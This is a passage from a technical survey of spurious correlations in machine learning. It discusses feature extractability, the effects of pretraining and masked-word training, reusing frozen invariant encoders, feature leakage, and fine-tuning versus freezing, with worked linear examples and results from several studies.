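where $p_i$ is the probability given by the classifier trained on the first $i$ blocks. An easy feature has a low cost because the classifier soon predicts it well. The ratio $\mathrm{MDL}(\text{spurious})/\mathrm{MDL}(\text{core})$ is above one if the core feature is easier to extract.

The first tests used a network without pretraining, trained on 200,000 sequences of ten numbers. The spurious feature was the presence of a 2. When the core feature was the presence of a 1, the ratio was about 1.3, and the errors disappeared when counterexamples made up 0.1% of the data. When the core feature was that the first and last numbers matched, the ratio was 0.001, and the network still failed when counterexamples made up a large share of the data.

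The same pattern appeared in 20 pairs of features in English sentences, where the task was to judge whether a sentence was grammatical. The rank correlation between the ratio and average test performance was 0.83 for RoBERTa, 0.79 for BERT, 0.73 for GPT-2 and 0.57 for T5. An older type of network with pretrained word vectors had a correlation of only 0.14 and mostly needed counterexamples in half its training data. The pretrained models could learn the core feature with no counterexamples if it was easier to extract than the spurious one. Lovering and colleagues caution that they had not shown the relationship to be causal, which would require changing a feature's extractability and seeing whether the model's choice changed with it.

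Their counterexamples also covered only one of the two empty cells, the one with the spurious feature but not the core feature. Like the third cell in the text study, they weaken the confounding without removing it. A model can therefore learn to reject inputs with only the spurious feature and still fail on those with only the core feature.

In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) extended the work to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its outputs, and found signs of that failure. They rewarded GPT-2 for writing a positive continuation of a film review if the prompt contained the core feature and a negative one if it did not. In one task, the core feature was a rating above six out of ten and the spurious feature was the word "review". After training without counterexamples,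 the model earned more reward on prompts that separated the two features when the core feature was relatively easy to extract.

The number of counterexamples needed also varied with extractability. On prompts with only the spurious feature, the easiest core feature needed no counterexamples, the rating needed them to make up 5% of the training prompts, and a feature based on counting spaces needed 50%. On prompts with only the core feature, extra counterexamples helped in the rating task but not reliably in the others. The evidence is limited to GPT-2, and the researchers discarded runs that did badly on prompts with neither feature.

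### Why predicting masked words might help

BERT and RoBERTa learn by filling in hidden words. Chiang (2021), in *On a Benefit of Mask Language Modeling*, argues that this training weakens the preference for simple features when the spurious feature is a word. The argument assumes that the rest of the sentence completely determines the label, and that the spurious word predicts the label well but not perfectly. A network trained from scratch tends to use the spurious word, because one word is much simpler than a whole context.

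A perfect masked-word model can calculate $\Pi = P(X_1 \mid X_2)$, the probability of each possible word given its context. This new feature depends only on the context. It also contains everything that the context reveals about the word, so once $\Pi$ is known, the word and the context are independent. Since the context determines the label, the word and the label are then independent too. Any information that the word carries about the label must therefore also be in $\Pi$:

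$$I(\Pi; Y) \geq I(X_1; Y),$$

where $I$ is mutual information. Chiang also proves that some linear classifier can learn from $\Pi$ with an error that shrinks at the same rate as for $X_1$. Pretraining thus turns part of a complicated context into a feature about as easy to use as the spurious word.

This advantage disappears when the data are fully confounded. If $X_1$ always matches the label, the context determines both, so $\Pi$ and $X_1$ each predict the label perfectly and the inequality becomes an equality. The proof also doesn't show that a real network will rely on $\Pi$. Developers normally fine-tune the whole model on unmasked sentences, where the original word is still available.

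Chiang tested the idea on hate-speech detection, where the spurious feature was the presence of group words such as "gay" or "black". A model without pretraining wrongly flagged 46.3% of the harmless test sentences that mentioned such groups. Pretraining that never masked the group words lowered this to 32.5%, and pretraining that could mask them, with the same expected number of masked words, lowered it to 25.7%. Predicting the spurious words thus accounted for about a third of the improvement, and other effects of pretraining accounted for the rest.

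### Extrapolation and dataset bias

Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024) argue in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* that, as a rule of thumb, pretraining helps a model extrapolate to inputs unlike any in its training data, such as night-time photographs after training on daytime ones. It does not, they argue, correct a bias in the training data when the test data contain the same kinds of input in different proportions.

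Their theoretical case is a linear classifier trained by gradient descent on the logistic loss. If the training inputs lie in a subspace $W$, the final weights are

$$\hat w = w^* + \mathrm{proj}_{W^\perp} w_{\text{init}}.$$

The data alone determine $w^*$, which lies in $W$. The second term is the part of the starting weights perpendicular to $W$. Training never changes this part, and pretraining can affect the result only through it.

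The coloured digits show what this implies for fully confounded data. Code shape and colour as −1 for a zero or green and 1 for a one or red, with starting weights $a$ and $b$. On every diagonal image the two values are equal, so training adds the same amount $k$ to both weights. The final score for a red zero is

$$-(a + k) + (b + k) = b - a.$$

The effect of the training data cancels out, so the classifier gets the red zero right only if it started with more weight on shape than on colour. (The theorem assumes that the loss has a minimum. The loss on these noiseless data has none, but the cancellation doesn't depend on that assumption.) In practice, a new head usually starts with weights near zero, so the encoder influences the result through the relative lengths of the two feature vectors, as it did for the probes.

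Cohen-Wang and colleagues measured how much a pretrained model's accuracy on test images that differed from the training images exceeded what they would expect from models trained from scratch with the same accuracy on ordinary test images. The gain was large when they flipped test images upside down or gave them a tint absent from training. It was close to zero when half the training images in each class had a tint characteristic of that class and the rest had random tints. But pretraining did help when 90% of the training images had the characteristic tint. The researchers suggest that counterexamples were then so rare that learning from them resembled extrapolation.

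Fully confounded data don't fit neatly into this division. They are biased in the everyday sense, but a red zero could never come from the diagonal, so testing on one requires extrapolation. Cohen-Wang and colleagues classify missing subgroups this way. Under their rule, pretraining can therefore help when there are no counterexamples, though it won't necessarily, and the results of Warstadt and colleagues on grammatical tasks are consistent with this. On HANS, pretraining didn't help after enough counterexamples were removed, probably because word overlap was still much easier to extract than sentence structure. Pretraining can also add a shortcut. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite a model that was pretrained on a dataset with a tennis-ball class and remained sensitive to tennis balls after fine-tuning on a task without that class.

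The division is also less sharp when there are a few counterexamples. In the linear theory, enough varied counterexamples leave no perpendicular part for pretraining to influence. Yet RoBERTa large scored 27 points higher on HANS than BERT trained from scratch, though both had the same 727 counterexamples available. Some of this gain could reflect better general language skills, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues' measure subtracts and raw accuracy does not. But a network without pretraining that scored 78.1% on MultiNLI still got only 49.1% on HANS, so better ordinary accuracy does not guarantee robustness. The theory describes the end result of training with fixed features and unlimited time, and it does not cover how many examples a network needs to learn a useful feature.

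That saving in examples may be the most practical benefit. In the CelebA photographs, 24% of the women but only 2% of the men are blond, and a pretrained model fine-tuned on the whole dataset to recognise blond hair was hardly more robust than models trained from scratch. Cohen-Wang and colleagues then made a set of 64 images by editing the hair in photographs of women to the opposite colour. Fine-tuning on this set gave a more robust model than fine-tuning on all of CelebA, and the model also extrapolated to men better than one trained from scratch. The edits made it clear that hair colour should decide the label, and pretraining let the model learn this from very few images.

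## Reusing an encoder that already ignores the feature

General pretraining helps with fully confounded data only if it happens to favour the core feature. A developer can instead choose a source task whose data contain counterexamples and use it to pretrain an encoder to ignore the spurious feature. The developer then freezes the encoder and trains only a new head on the confounded target task.

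With the coloured digits, the source task could be to distinguish 2s from 3s, each in green or red ink at random. Ink colour doesn't help with that task, so training does little to make the encoder represent it. The target task is still to distinguish green 0s from red 1s.

### Why diagonal data would be enough

Let $\Phi$ be the frozen encoder, $x$ a target image and $x'$ the same image in the other colour. Suppose the encoder gives the same output for both:

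$$\Phi(x) = \Phi(x').$$

A head $h$ receives nothing except the encoder's output, so for every possible head

$$h(\Phi(x)) = h(\Phi(x')).$$

Because the encoder ignores colour and recolouring a digit doesn't change its label, the head is right about both versions or wrong about both. If the red 0s at test time look like recoloured green 0s, accuracy is the same for both, and likewise for 1s. A head that correctly classifies 99% of green 0s and 99% of red 1s therefore has a worst-group accuracy of 99%, even though two of the four groups were missing from its training data. Diagonal validation images are also enough for choosing the head's settings.

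This is consistent with the swap argument, because the same classifier would fail if the target task were to sort by ink. The missing information comes from the counterexamples in the source task and from someone's judgement that ink is also irrelevant to the target task.

The proof assumes that the encoder is invariant to the feature on the target images as well as the source images, records whatever distinguishes the target classes, and stays invariant while the head trains.

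The first condition is hard to check. A developer who can recolour the target images can test the encoder on them, but could also add the recoloured copies to the training set with their original labels, which would make the source task unnecessary. Reusing a frozen encoder is most useful when nobody can edit the spurious feature, and in that case developers cannot fully test whether the encoder ignores it.

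### Whether invariance carries over to new classes

Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?*, studied this within a single task. They made three versions of a set of images of 49 handwritten Japanese characters, one with each image rotated at random, one with the background brightness changed, and one with the strokes thickened or thinned. They also made the classes very unequal in size, with 4,828 training images in the largest and five in the smallest. A rotated character is still the same character, so a network could in principle learn to ignore rotation from the large classes and do the same for the small ones.

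To measure invariance, they transformed test images again and calculated how much the predicted probabilities changed. The changes were much larger for small classes. Training on images from small classes more often reduced the problem but did not remove it. The pattern also persisted when every class had the same number of original characters and the small classes differed only in having fewer transformed versions of them. Learning invariance seemed to require training images in which the irrelevant feature varied within each class. This is discouraging for reusing a frozen encoder, because the feature never varies within a class in fully confounded data.

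Zhou and colleagues had more success transferring the transformation. They trained a second network to imitate the variation in the data without giving it class labels, then used it to make altered copies of images from small classes. This raised average accuracy across the classes from 42.2% with resampling alone to 50.0% for background brightness, and from 39.5% to 49.2% for stroke thickness. It did not improve accuracy on photographs of 8,142 species, possibly because the second network was too weak. For the coloured digits, the equivalent would be to learn recolouring from twos and threes and apply it to zeros and ones, which would produce labelled counterexamples.

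Results on encoders themselves are more encouraging. In *Understanding the Role of Invariance in Transfer Learning*, Speicher, Nanda and Gummadi (2024) pasted pictures of objects onto nature photographs and applied transformations such as rotation, blur or a change of hue. They trained a separate encoder for each of 18 transformations and measured its sensitivity. Sensitivity is the average distance between the representations of two images that differ only in the transformation, divided by the average distance between the representations of any two images. A fully invariant encoder would score 0.

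| Test images | Encoder trained on this transformation | Encoder trained on another | Encoder trained on none |
|---|---|---|---|
| The training objects | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| New objects | 0.15 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Random patterns | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Everyday photographs (CIFAR-10) | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.44 |

The invariance transferred almost completely to new objects, but only weakly to random patterns and ordinary photographs. So how well it transfers seems to depend on how closely the target images resemble the source images.

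Speicher and colleagues also froze encoders trained on 30 objects and trained linear heads to recognise 30 others. Encoders that had learned the target's transformations did much better than those that had learned different ones. In most comparisons on these images, matching the transformations mattered more than the network's design or the amount of pretraining data, which ranged from 1,000 to 500,000 images. Extra invariances did no harm unless they removed something the target needed, but missing ones quickly lowered accuracy. However, the target data showed every object under many transformations, so the heads could also have learned what to ignore from that data.

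The design of the source task may explain why the two studies differ. In Zhou and colleagues' unequal data, one character made up 61% of the training images, so a network could do fairly well by learning what that character looks like at every angle. It could also memorise the few training images in the small classes. Speicher and colleagues used 30 equally common objects, which makes it harder to learn each object's variations separately. If this is right, a source task with all the digits from two to nine would be better than one with only twos and threes.

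Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018) propose a similar kind of reuse for fairness in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*. In their setting, an organisation passes a representation on to others without knowing how they will use it. The researchers train the representation against an adversary to prevent unfair predictions about groups of people, and report that it is useful for new tasks and gives fair predictions on them. The extra information here is the choice of which groups to protect.

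Their fairness criteria apply to groups, though, and are weaker than the condition in the proof. Suppose an encoder outputs +1 for green 0s and red 1s, and −1 for red 0s and green 1s. If all four are equally common, the output is independent of colour, so an adversary can't use it to predict colour better than chance. But recolouring any image flips the output's sign. On the diagonal target data, this encoder would output +1 for every image, so no head could learn the task.

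### How a small leak can decide the outcome

A trained encoder is rarely exactly invariant, and a low sensitivity score doesn't guarantee that the head will ignore whatever information about the feature remains. Suppose the encoder outputs two numbers. The first records shape and averages +1 for ones and −1 for zeros, with a noise standard deviation of 1. The second leaks colour and averages +0.1 for red and −0.1 for green, with a noise standard deviation of 0.05. The noise in the two numbers is independent.

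The best linear head for the diagonal data weights each number by its signal divided by its noise variance:

$$w_{\text{shape}} = \frac{1}{1^2} = 1, \qquad w_{\text{leak}} = \frac{0.1}{0.05^2} = 40.$$

A positive score means "one". Red ones, which appear in training, get an average score of $1 \times 1 + 40 \times 0.1 = 5$. Green ones get

$$1 \times 1 - 40 \times 0.1 = 1 - 4 = -3,$$

so the head calls most of them zeros. It follows colour even though the leak is only a tenth the size of the shape signal, because the leak is more reliable. The average colour signal is two standard deviations from zero and the average shape signal only one. In general, the average score for a recoloured one is

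$$\left(\frac{\text{shape signal}}{\text{shape noise}}\right)^2 - \left(\frac{\text{colour signal}}{\text{colour noise}}\right)^2.$$

If the noise follows a bell curve, the accuracies are as follows.

| Noise in the leak | Average score for a recoloured one | Accuracy on diagonal images | Accuracy on recoloured images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −3 | 98.7% | 9.0% |
| 0.1 | 0 | 92.1% | 50.0% |
| 0.2 | 0.75 | 86.8% | 74.9% |
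| No leak | 1 | 84.1% | 84.1% |

A developer who compared these encoders on diagonal validation images would choose the worst one. Measuring sensitivity would not clearly reveal the problem either. Recolouring an image moves the representation by 0.2, about 12% of the average distance between two images. That is slightly less than the 14% or 15% that Speicher and colleagues measured for their most invariant encoders.

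Training the head with a very strong penalty on large weights protects against a small leak. The weights become proportional to the signals alone, as they were for the probes in the text study. They are then 1 and 0.1, the average score for a recoloured one is $1 - 0.01 = 0.99$, and accuracy on recoloured images is about 84%. But accuracy on diagonal images also falls to about 84%, so tuning on diagonal validation data would remove the penalty.

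Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, explain the effect of the penalty. If $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the representation in direction $j$, and $v_j$ is how much one standard deviation in that direction changes the score, then the penalty on the head's weights is proportional to

$$\sum_j \frac{v_j^2}{\lambda_j}.$$

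Directions with little variance are therefore harder for a classifier to use. Holstege and colleagues see this as a problem because spurious features often have large variance. They recommend whitening, which rescales the representation so that every direction has the same variance. In their simulations, where 10% of the training examples were counterexamples, whitening gave nearly perfect worst-group accuracy as long as there were fewer noise dimensions than training examples.

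When the leak is small, whitening has the opposite effect because it enlarges the leak along with everything else. In the example above, whitening followed by a strong penalty gives the same head as before, with weights in a 1 to 40 ratio.

The theorem of Holstege and colleagues also shows how much whitening depends on counterexamples. They assume that the core and spurious features have the same relative noise $\sigma$, and that the spurious feature has a correlation of $\rho$ with the label. After allowing for the features' scales, the ratio of the spurious weight to the core weight approaches

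$$\frac{\rho\,\sigma^2}{1 + \sigma^2 - \rho^2}.$$

With $\sigma = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.8$, as in their simulations, the ratio is about 2%. As $\rho$ approaches 1, so does the ratio. In the limit, the two features get equal weight and recoloured images score zero on average. Whitening stops the head from giving features more weight because they are large, but it can't by itself make the head give more weight to the core feature.

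A real encoder can contain the right feature and still lead to a head that uses the wrong one. Bai, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *From Invariant Representations to Invariant Data*, trained linear heads on a frozen CLIP encoder for the published version of Colored MNIST. An ordinary head scored 85.2% on images like those in training and 9.3% on images with reversed colours. They then added pairs of images that differed in colour and required the head to score both members of a pair equally. For a linear head with weights $\theta$, this means

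$$\theta^\top\big(\Phi(x) - \Phi(x')\big) = 0.$$

With this constraint, the head scored 74.0% and 69.3%, where any classifier that ignores colour can score at most 75%. CLIP's features therefore captured the digits' shapes well enough, but the ordinary head had used colour instead. That isn't surprising, because CLIP wasn't trained to ignore colour and the published labels agree with colour more often than with shape. The experiment shows how a head behaves when the encoder's features still carry a lot of colour information, but it doesn't test an encoder that has learned to ignore colour.

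The constraint suggests a way to repair a leaky encoder. It doesn't use labels, so the pairs could in principle come from the source task, as long as colour shifts the representation in the same direction in both tasks. Ideally, each pair removes one spurious direction, and Bai and colleagues needed only 20 exact pairs in a simulation with 20 such directions. With noisy pairs, they apply the constraint only to the main directions in which paired examples differ, because constraining every direction might force the head to give up useful features too.

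### Features that pretraining discards

Training an encoder to ignore ink may also train it to ignore something the target needs. Speicher and colleagues demonstrated this by pasting small objects at random onto CIFAR-10 photographs. They pretrained encoders in different ways, froze them and trained new heads on the combined images. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing gives 10% accuracy.

| Pretraining | New head for the photograph's class | New head for the object |
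|---|---|---|
| Photographs without objects, labelled by photograph | 89% | 56% |
| Photographs with objects, labelled by photograph | 97% | 15% |
| Photographs with objects, labelled by object | 13% | 100% |

An encoder that had never seen the objects distinguished them much better than one that had seen them as irrelevant clutter. When the encoder is reused frozen, this effect is desirable if the clutter is ink colour, but it is a serious problem if the clutter is the target's core feature. For example, if loops appeared in some twos and equally often in threes, the encoder might learn to ignore loops, which would have helped to distinguish zeros from ones.

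*An empirical study of task and feature correlations* (Mohamud and Brink, 2025) describes the simplest version of this loss. Alice trains a network, and Bob reuses its encoder with his own head. Each input has two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$. Alice's labels depend only on $x_1$ and Bob's only on $x_2$. Alice's encoder outputs a single number, $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$. If the features are uncorrelated, training sets $w_2$ to zero, so Bob's head can only guess. If they are correlated, Alice's encoder also uses some of $x_2$, which helps Bob.

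Larger networks ignored the irrelevant feature less completely. Mohamud and Brink placed pictures of two uncorrelated digits side by side, trained Alice's network on the left digit, and gave Bob a new head for the right one. In a fully connected network, Bob's head reached about 49% accuracy when both digits were handwritten, against 10% for guessing. When Alice's digit came from a photograph of a house number, which is harder to read, Bob's accuracy on the handwritten digit was about 69%. When Alice's digit was handwritten and Bob's came from a house number, his accuracy was about 20%. The results were similar even when Alice's network started with no weight on Bob's half of the picture.

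These leftovers help Bob, but they are leaks in the sense used above. An encoder that accidentally keeps shape features it doesn't need may keep colour too, and the digit results suggest that easily read features are preserved best. The first and second conditions therefore conflict. A developer wants the encoder to discard one irrelevant feature while keeping all the others that might matter later, but ordinary training on the source task doesn't distinguish between them.

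Encoders can also lose features that were relevant to the source task. Yang, Zhang and Bottou (2025), in *These Are Not All the Features You Are Looking For*, argue that networks tend to stop learning new features once the existing ones account for the labels. In their example, positive points lie at $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$ and negative points at $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$. No straight line separates the two classes, so the best linear classifier misclassifies the rarest point. If that point is $(-1, 0)$, the first coordinate alone classifies the other three, and a network biased toward using few features will keep only that coordinate.

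Now suppose the target task contains both positive points and only the negative point $(0, 1)$. The second coordinate would separate the classes, but the encoder has discarded it. The first coordinate is 1 or −1 for the positives and 0 for the negative, so no head that applies a single threshold to it can separate them, even though the pretraining data included all of the target's examples.

As evidence from real networks, Yang and colleagues cite earlier experiments on images that joined a handwritten digit to a picture of clothing or a photograph. The researchers pretrained encoders on data with a 99% spurious correlation, then trained new heads on balanced data. Accuracy was 94% for clothing and 81% for photographs, compared with 97% and 90% for networks trained directly on the balanced data. So the new heads could recover most, but not all, of the core feature from encoders pretrained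 on heavily biased data.

One remedy is to join the outputs of several encoders. Yang and colleagues report that a linear head reached 46.6% accuracy on a collection of species photographs when it used four networks trained separately on the same images, differing only in their random starting points. It reached 37.3% with a single network of the same total size. The four networks had evidently kept different features. But the joined outputs contain at least as much information about colour as any single encoder's output.

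### Freezing and fine-tuning

If a frozen encoder lacks something the target needs, the usual solution is to fine-tune it on the target data. With confounded data, this risks undoing the invariance. A small linear model shows how. Let $s$ and $c$ be shape and colour, each coded as 1 or −1, and let $\gamma$ be the strength of colour relative to shape in the raw image. The classifier's score is

$$v\,(b_1 s + b_2 \gamma c),$$

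where $v$ is the head and $b_1$ and $b_2$ belong to the encoder. Pretraining has produced an invariant encoder with $b_1 = 1$ and $b_2 = 0$, and the head starts at zero. On diagonal images, $s$ and $c$ both equal the label, so every training step changes $b_1$ and $b_2$ in the proportion $1 : \gamma$. As soon as the head is no longer zero, the encoder starts to pick up colour.

The table shows the final scores for the digit one when training minimises the squared difference between the score and the label. A negative score means the classifier gets the digit wrong.

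| Strength of colour ($\gamma$) | Red one, frozen or fine-tuned | Green one, frozen | Green one, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | −0.11 |

The change doesn't show up in the training scores. Fine-tuning doesn't immediately destroy the benefit of pretraining, since the classifier fails only once colour is several times stronger than shape. But with the usual logarithmic loss, which keeps falling as scores grow, the classifier would fail for any $\gamma$ above 1 with enough training.

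*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) analyses a more general version of this model. It proves that fine-tuning changes the encoder only in the directions that the training inputs cover. The head adapts to the changed features but receives unchanged ones on unfamiliar inputs. If the pretrained features are good enough, a new head on a frozen encoder has a much smaller error on such inputs than a fine-tuned network.

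They tested this on ten pairs of datasets in which the test images differed from the training images. In one pair, the training images were sketches and the test images were photographs, clip art and paintings. In another, the training images were satellite pictures of North America and the test images showed Africa and Europe.

| | Images like the training data | Different images |
|---|---|---|
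| Fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| New head on a frozen encoder | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| New head first, then fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Stopping fine-tuning early did not close the gap. Even when the researchers used the unfamiliar test images to choose the learning rate and stopping point, fine-tuning averaged 61.3% and frozen encoders averaged 67.1%. But fine-tuning did better than frozen encoders when the test images closely resembled the training images, and it could also do better when the pretrained encoder was worse.

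None of the ten pairs had a planted spurious feature, so these figures only indirectly support freezing an encoder to preserve its invariance. Speicher and colleagues provide more direct evidence. When they fine-tuned whole networks, those pretrained with the right invariances kept their advantage with little fine-tuning data, but the advantage shrank as the data increased.

Training the head first works in the small model because the head fits the diagonal data before fine-tuning begins. The squared error is then already zero, so fine-tuning doesn't change the encoder. The logarithmic loss never quite reaches zero, so the encoder would still drift towards colour, but more slowly. The good results in the last row of the table may therefore not extend to long fine-tuning on fully confounded data.

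Zhong, Pan and Lei (2024), in *Bridging Domains with Approximately Shared Features*, propose a compromise between freezing and free fine-tuning. They first learn features whose relation to the label is fairly stable across several source environments. During fine-tuning, they then penalise predictions that those features could not have produced. Let $p$ be the list of the classifier's predictions on the target training images, and $P$ the projection onto the lists that the shared features can produce on the same images. The penalty is proportional to

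$$\| p - Pp \|^2.$$

The penalty can discourage the use of colour if the target data contain counterexamples. But on fully confounded data without noise, the shape rule and the colour rule make the same predictions, so the penalty is zero for both. Freezing the encoder doesn't have this weakness, because it restricts what the classifier can compute on any image, including those missing from the training data.

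### The closest experiment

Tsoy and Konstantinov came close to testing frozen reuse when they studied which layers of a network are responsible for shortcuts in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025). They used Waterbirds, CelebA and a version of CIFAR-10 with a handwritten digit blended into the corner of each photograph. The spurious feature, such as the digit or background, almost always predicted the label in the skewed data but did not predict it in the clean data.

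They trained one network on clean data, one on skewed data, and hybrids whose early layers came from the clean network while the later layers learned from skewed data. Writing $E$ for the error rate on clean test images, they split the damage caused by the skew into two parts:

$$E_{\text{skewed}} - E_{\text{clean}} = (E_{\text{skewed}} - E_{\text{hybrid}}) + (E_{\text{hybrid}} - E_{\text{clean}}).$$

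Tsoy and Konstantinov found that the early layers contributed most to encoding the spurious feature, while the deeper layers mostly contributed to forgetting the core feature. No single group of layers accounted for all the damage. The first finding gives some support to reusing frozen early layers that ignore the spurious feature, since the rest of the network then has less of it to exploit. But the deeper layers can still forget the core feature. The pattern also varied a lot between datasets and types of network, and Tsoy and Konstantinov concluded that a general remedy targeting particular layers would be hard to design.

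The hybrids had two advantages that reusing a frozen encoder on fully confounded data would lack. Their early layers had learned from clean examples of the same task, which included labelled counterexamples for the target classes. Their later layers also had some counterexamples, because one in every 16 or 128 examples in the skewed data was clean. None of these studies combined an encoder trained on a different task with a target whose training data had no counterexamples.

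## Twelve transfers between tasks that share a bias

Bao and colleagues came close to that combination by reusing encoders on a different task whose training data had a strong but imperfect spurious correlation. The reused encoders mostly didn't help, so the researchers transferred a representation of the spurious feature instead. That worked almost as well as knowing the feature's true value for every example, but it depended on the counterexamples that remained in the target data.

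### The tasks

Each experiment used two tasks with the same spurious feature. The source task had two environments, in which the feature agreed with the label at different rates. The target task had only one environment, and its validation set was as biased as its training set.

| Data | Tasks | Spurious feature | Transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | naming odd digits, naming even digits | colour | 2 |
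| Beer reviews | judging opinions of look, aroma or palate | a planted word | 6 |
| Medical abstracts | two questions about gene mutations | mention of breast cancer | 2 |
| Bird photographs | two bird-classification tasks | background | 2 |

Eight of the 12 transfers involve text, so averages over all 12 mostly reflect the text results. In the digit tasks, the correlation between colour and label in the target data was 0.87, so the colour matched the label about nine times in ten.

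### Training on another environment's mistakes

Bao and colleagues trained the source classifier with their earlier method, predict-then-interpolate (PI). PI trains a separate classifier on each environment and tests it on the other, where its mistakes show which feature it relied on too much.

In the published Colored MNIST, for example, a classifier trained on the environment where colour agrees with the label 90% of the time will follow colour. We can then run it on 1,000 images labelled 0 from the other environment, where colour agrees with the label 80% of the time.

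| | Green images | Red images |
|---|---|---|
| Number of images | 800 | 200 |
| Classifier's answer | 0 (right) | 1 (wrong) |
| Shape agrees with the label | 75% | 75% |

Separating the right answers from the wrong ones has separated the images by colour, although nobody recorded the colours. It has not separated them by shape, because shape and colour are independent among images with the same label.

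PI then uses the first classifier's right and wrong predictions as the groups for group DRO. The colour rule scores 100% on the images that the classifier got right and 0% on its mistakes, while the shape rule scores 75% on both, so minimising the worst group's loss favours shape. "Interpolate" refers to mixing the groups, and group DRO minimises the loss on the worst mixture. Colour is uncorrelated with the label in an equal mixture of the two groups, but correlated with it in every mixture of the original environments.

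The method needs counterexamples in the source data. If colour matched the label in every image of both environments, classifiers that relied on colour would make no mistakes, and PI would have no second group.

### Reusing the encoder directly

The researchers tried three ways of transferring the source encoder. They froze it and trained a new head, fine-tuned it on the target data, or trained one shared encoder on both tasks at once. Fine-tuning averaged 55.8% over the 12 transfers and joint training 56.4%, barely above the 55.2% for ordinary training on the target data alone. Frozen reuse did much worse on average, but it did well on birds. (The last column follows from the others.)

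| | All 12 transfers | The two bird transfers | The other ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 55.2% | 75.1% and 81.8% | about 51% |
| Frozen reuse | 43.7% | 94.6% and 87.8% | about 34% |

On the digits, frozen reuse was slightly better than ordinary training, but both scored below 20%, the accuracy expected from guessing among five digits. The low average must therefore come from the text tasks, where frozen reuse was at least 20 points behind ordinary training on average.

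Bao and colleagues attribute the contrast to how well low-level features transfer. The early features of an image network are useful for many image tasks, but the words that praise a beer's look are different from those that praise its palate. Training an encoder on opinions about look gives it little incentive to represent words about palate, so the text results partly reflect a failure to represent the core feature, as well as any remaining bias. The two problems also make each other worse. In the earlier leak calculation, the outcome depended on the strength of the core signal relative to the leaked one, so when the core signal is weak, a small leak is enough to mislead the head.

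Reusing the frozen encoder probably worked well on the bird tasks because the features that distinguish some birds also help to distinguish others. The bird results are the study's best evidence that the benefit of an invariant encoder can transfer to a new task, but they cover only two transfers from one collection of images.

A simpler digit experiment separates the effects of freezing and fine-tuning. The source task was to distinguish 0s from 1s and the target task 2s from 3s, and the correlation between colour and label was reversed in the test images. On the source task, the classifier had done as well as one with direct access to the colours. These are Bao and colleagues' results on the target task:

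| Method | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 11% |
| Fine-tuning the source encoder | 11% |
| Frozen reuse | 41% |
| Transferring the spurious feature | 72% |
| Training with the true colours known | 75% |

Fine-tuning lost the entire benefit of the source task, with accuracy at 11%. Freezing the encoder gave 41%, which closed nearly half of the gap between ordinary training and training with known colours but was still worse than guessing. The researchers describe both as failures, and neither produced a usable classifier, but the large difference in accuracy supports freezing over fine-tuning.

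In one respect this test is harder than fully confounded data. The top score of 75% suggests that a quarter of the labels are wrong, as in the published Colored MNIST. Colour then predicts the target labels better than shape does, so a new head becomes more accurate on the training data by using any colour information left in the frozen features. The experiment shows that such leaked information can ruin the reuse of frozen features, but the damage might be smaller with clean labels and a perfect correlation, because colour would then predict the labels no better than shape.

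### An unbiased head on a biased encoder

A classifier can ignore colour on one task and still pass on an encoder that fails on the next. Bao and colleagues explain that the classifier can make unbiased predictions while its internal representation still encodes the spurious feature. PI only requires the final predictions to perform well in every group, and the head can achieve this by cancelling out colour information in the representation.

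Suppose shape $s$ and colour $c$ are each coded as 1 or −1, and the encoder outputs two numbers:

$$r_1 = s + c, \qquad r_2 = s - c.$$

A source head that adds $r_1$ and $r_2$ gets $2s$, so recolouring an image doesn't change its score, even though both $r_1$ and $r_2$ change. If a new head is then trained on diagonal target images, where $s = c$, $r_2$ is always zero, so a head that starts with zero weights will put all its weight on $r_1$. It will give every recoloured image a score of zero, which is no better than guessing. The source classifier was invariant to recolouring, but the encoder did not satisfy $\Phi(x) = \Phi(x')$, the condition that makes it safe to reuse a frozen encoder.

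In *BiasFlow*, Deng, Lin and Yang (2026) found the same problem within a single task. They trained networks to recognise blond hair in the CelebA photographs, where blond men are rare. A network trained with group DRO had a worst-group accuracy of 86.3%. When they froze its encoder and trained a new head on the ordinary, biased training data, worst-group accuracy fell to 40.7%, almost the same as the 40.0% they got with an ordinarily trained encoder. The group DRO encoder still contained the core feature, since new heads trained on balanced data reached roughly 79% to 84% across the encoders they tested. A separate linear classifier could identify the person's gender from the group DRO encoder's output 92.5% of the time.

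So a good worst-group score on the source task is weak evidence that an encoder is safe to reuse. A more informative test is to train a new head on deliberately biased source data and check whether it fails on the source task's counterexamples.

Deng and colleagues also tried to fix the encoder during training, by bringing the average representations of men and women with the same hair colour closer together. With $C$ classes, $d$ numbers in the representation and $\mu(y, s)$ for the average representation of people with label $y$ and gender $s$, the penalty is

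$$\frac{1}{C} \sum_{y} \frac{\| \mu(y, 1) - \mu(y, 0) \|^2}{d}.$$

In the example with $r_1$ and $r_2$, this penalty would be large even though the head ignores colour, because the penalty applies to the encoder's output, not the predictions. Adding it to group DRO raised worst-group accuracy with a new biased head from 40.7% to 64.1%, and lowered the accuracy of the gender classifier to 72.2%. Results were mixed when the encoders were reused to recognise smiles. Matching the averages removes only part of the information about gender, because the spread or shape of the two distributions can still differ. The method also needs gender labels for the training images.

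### Transferring the spurious feature

The reused encoder still carried the spurious feature, so Bao and colleagues decided to use it. Their method, TOFU ("transfer of unstable features"), learns a representation of colour from the source task, then uses that representation to group the target images.

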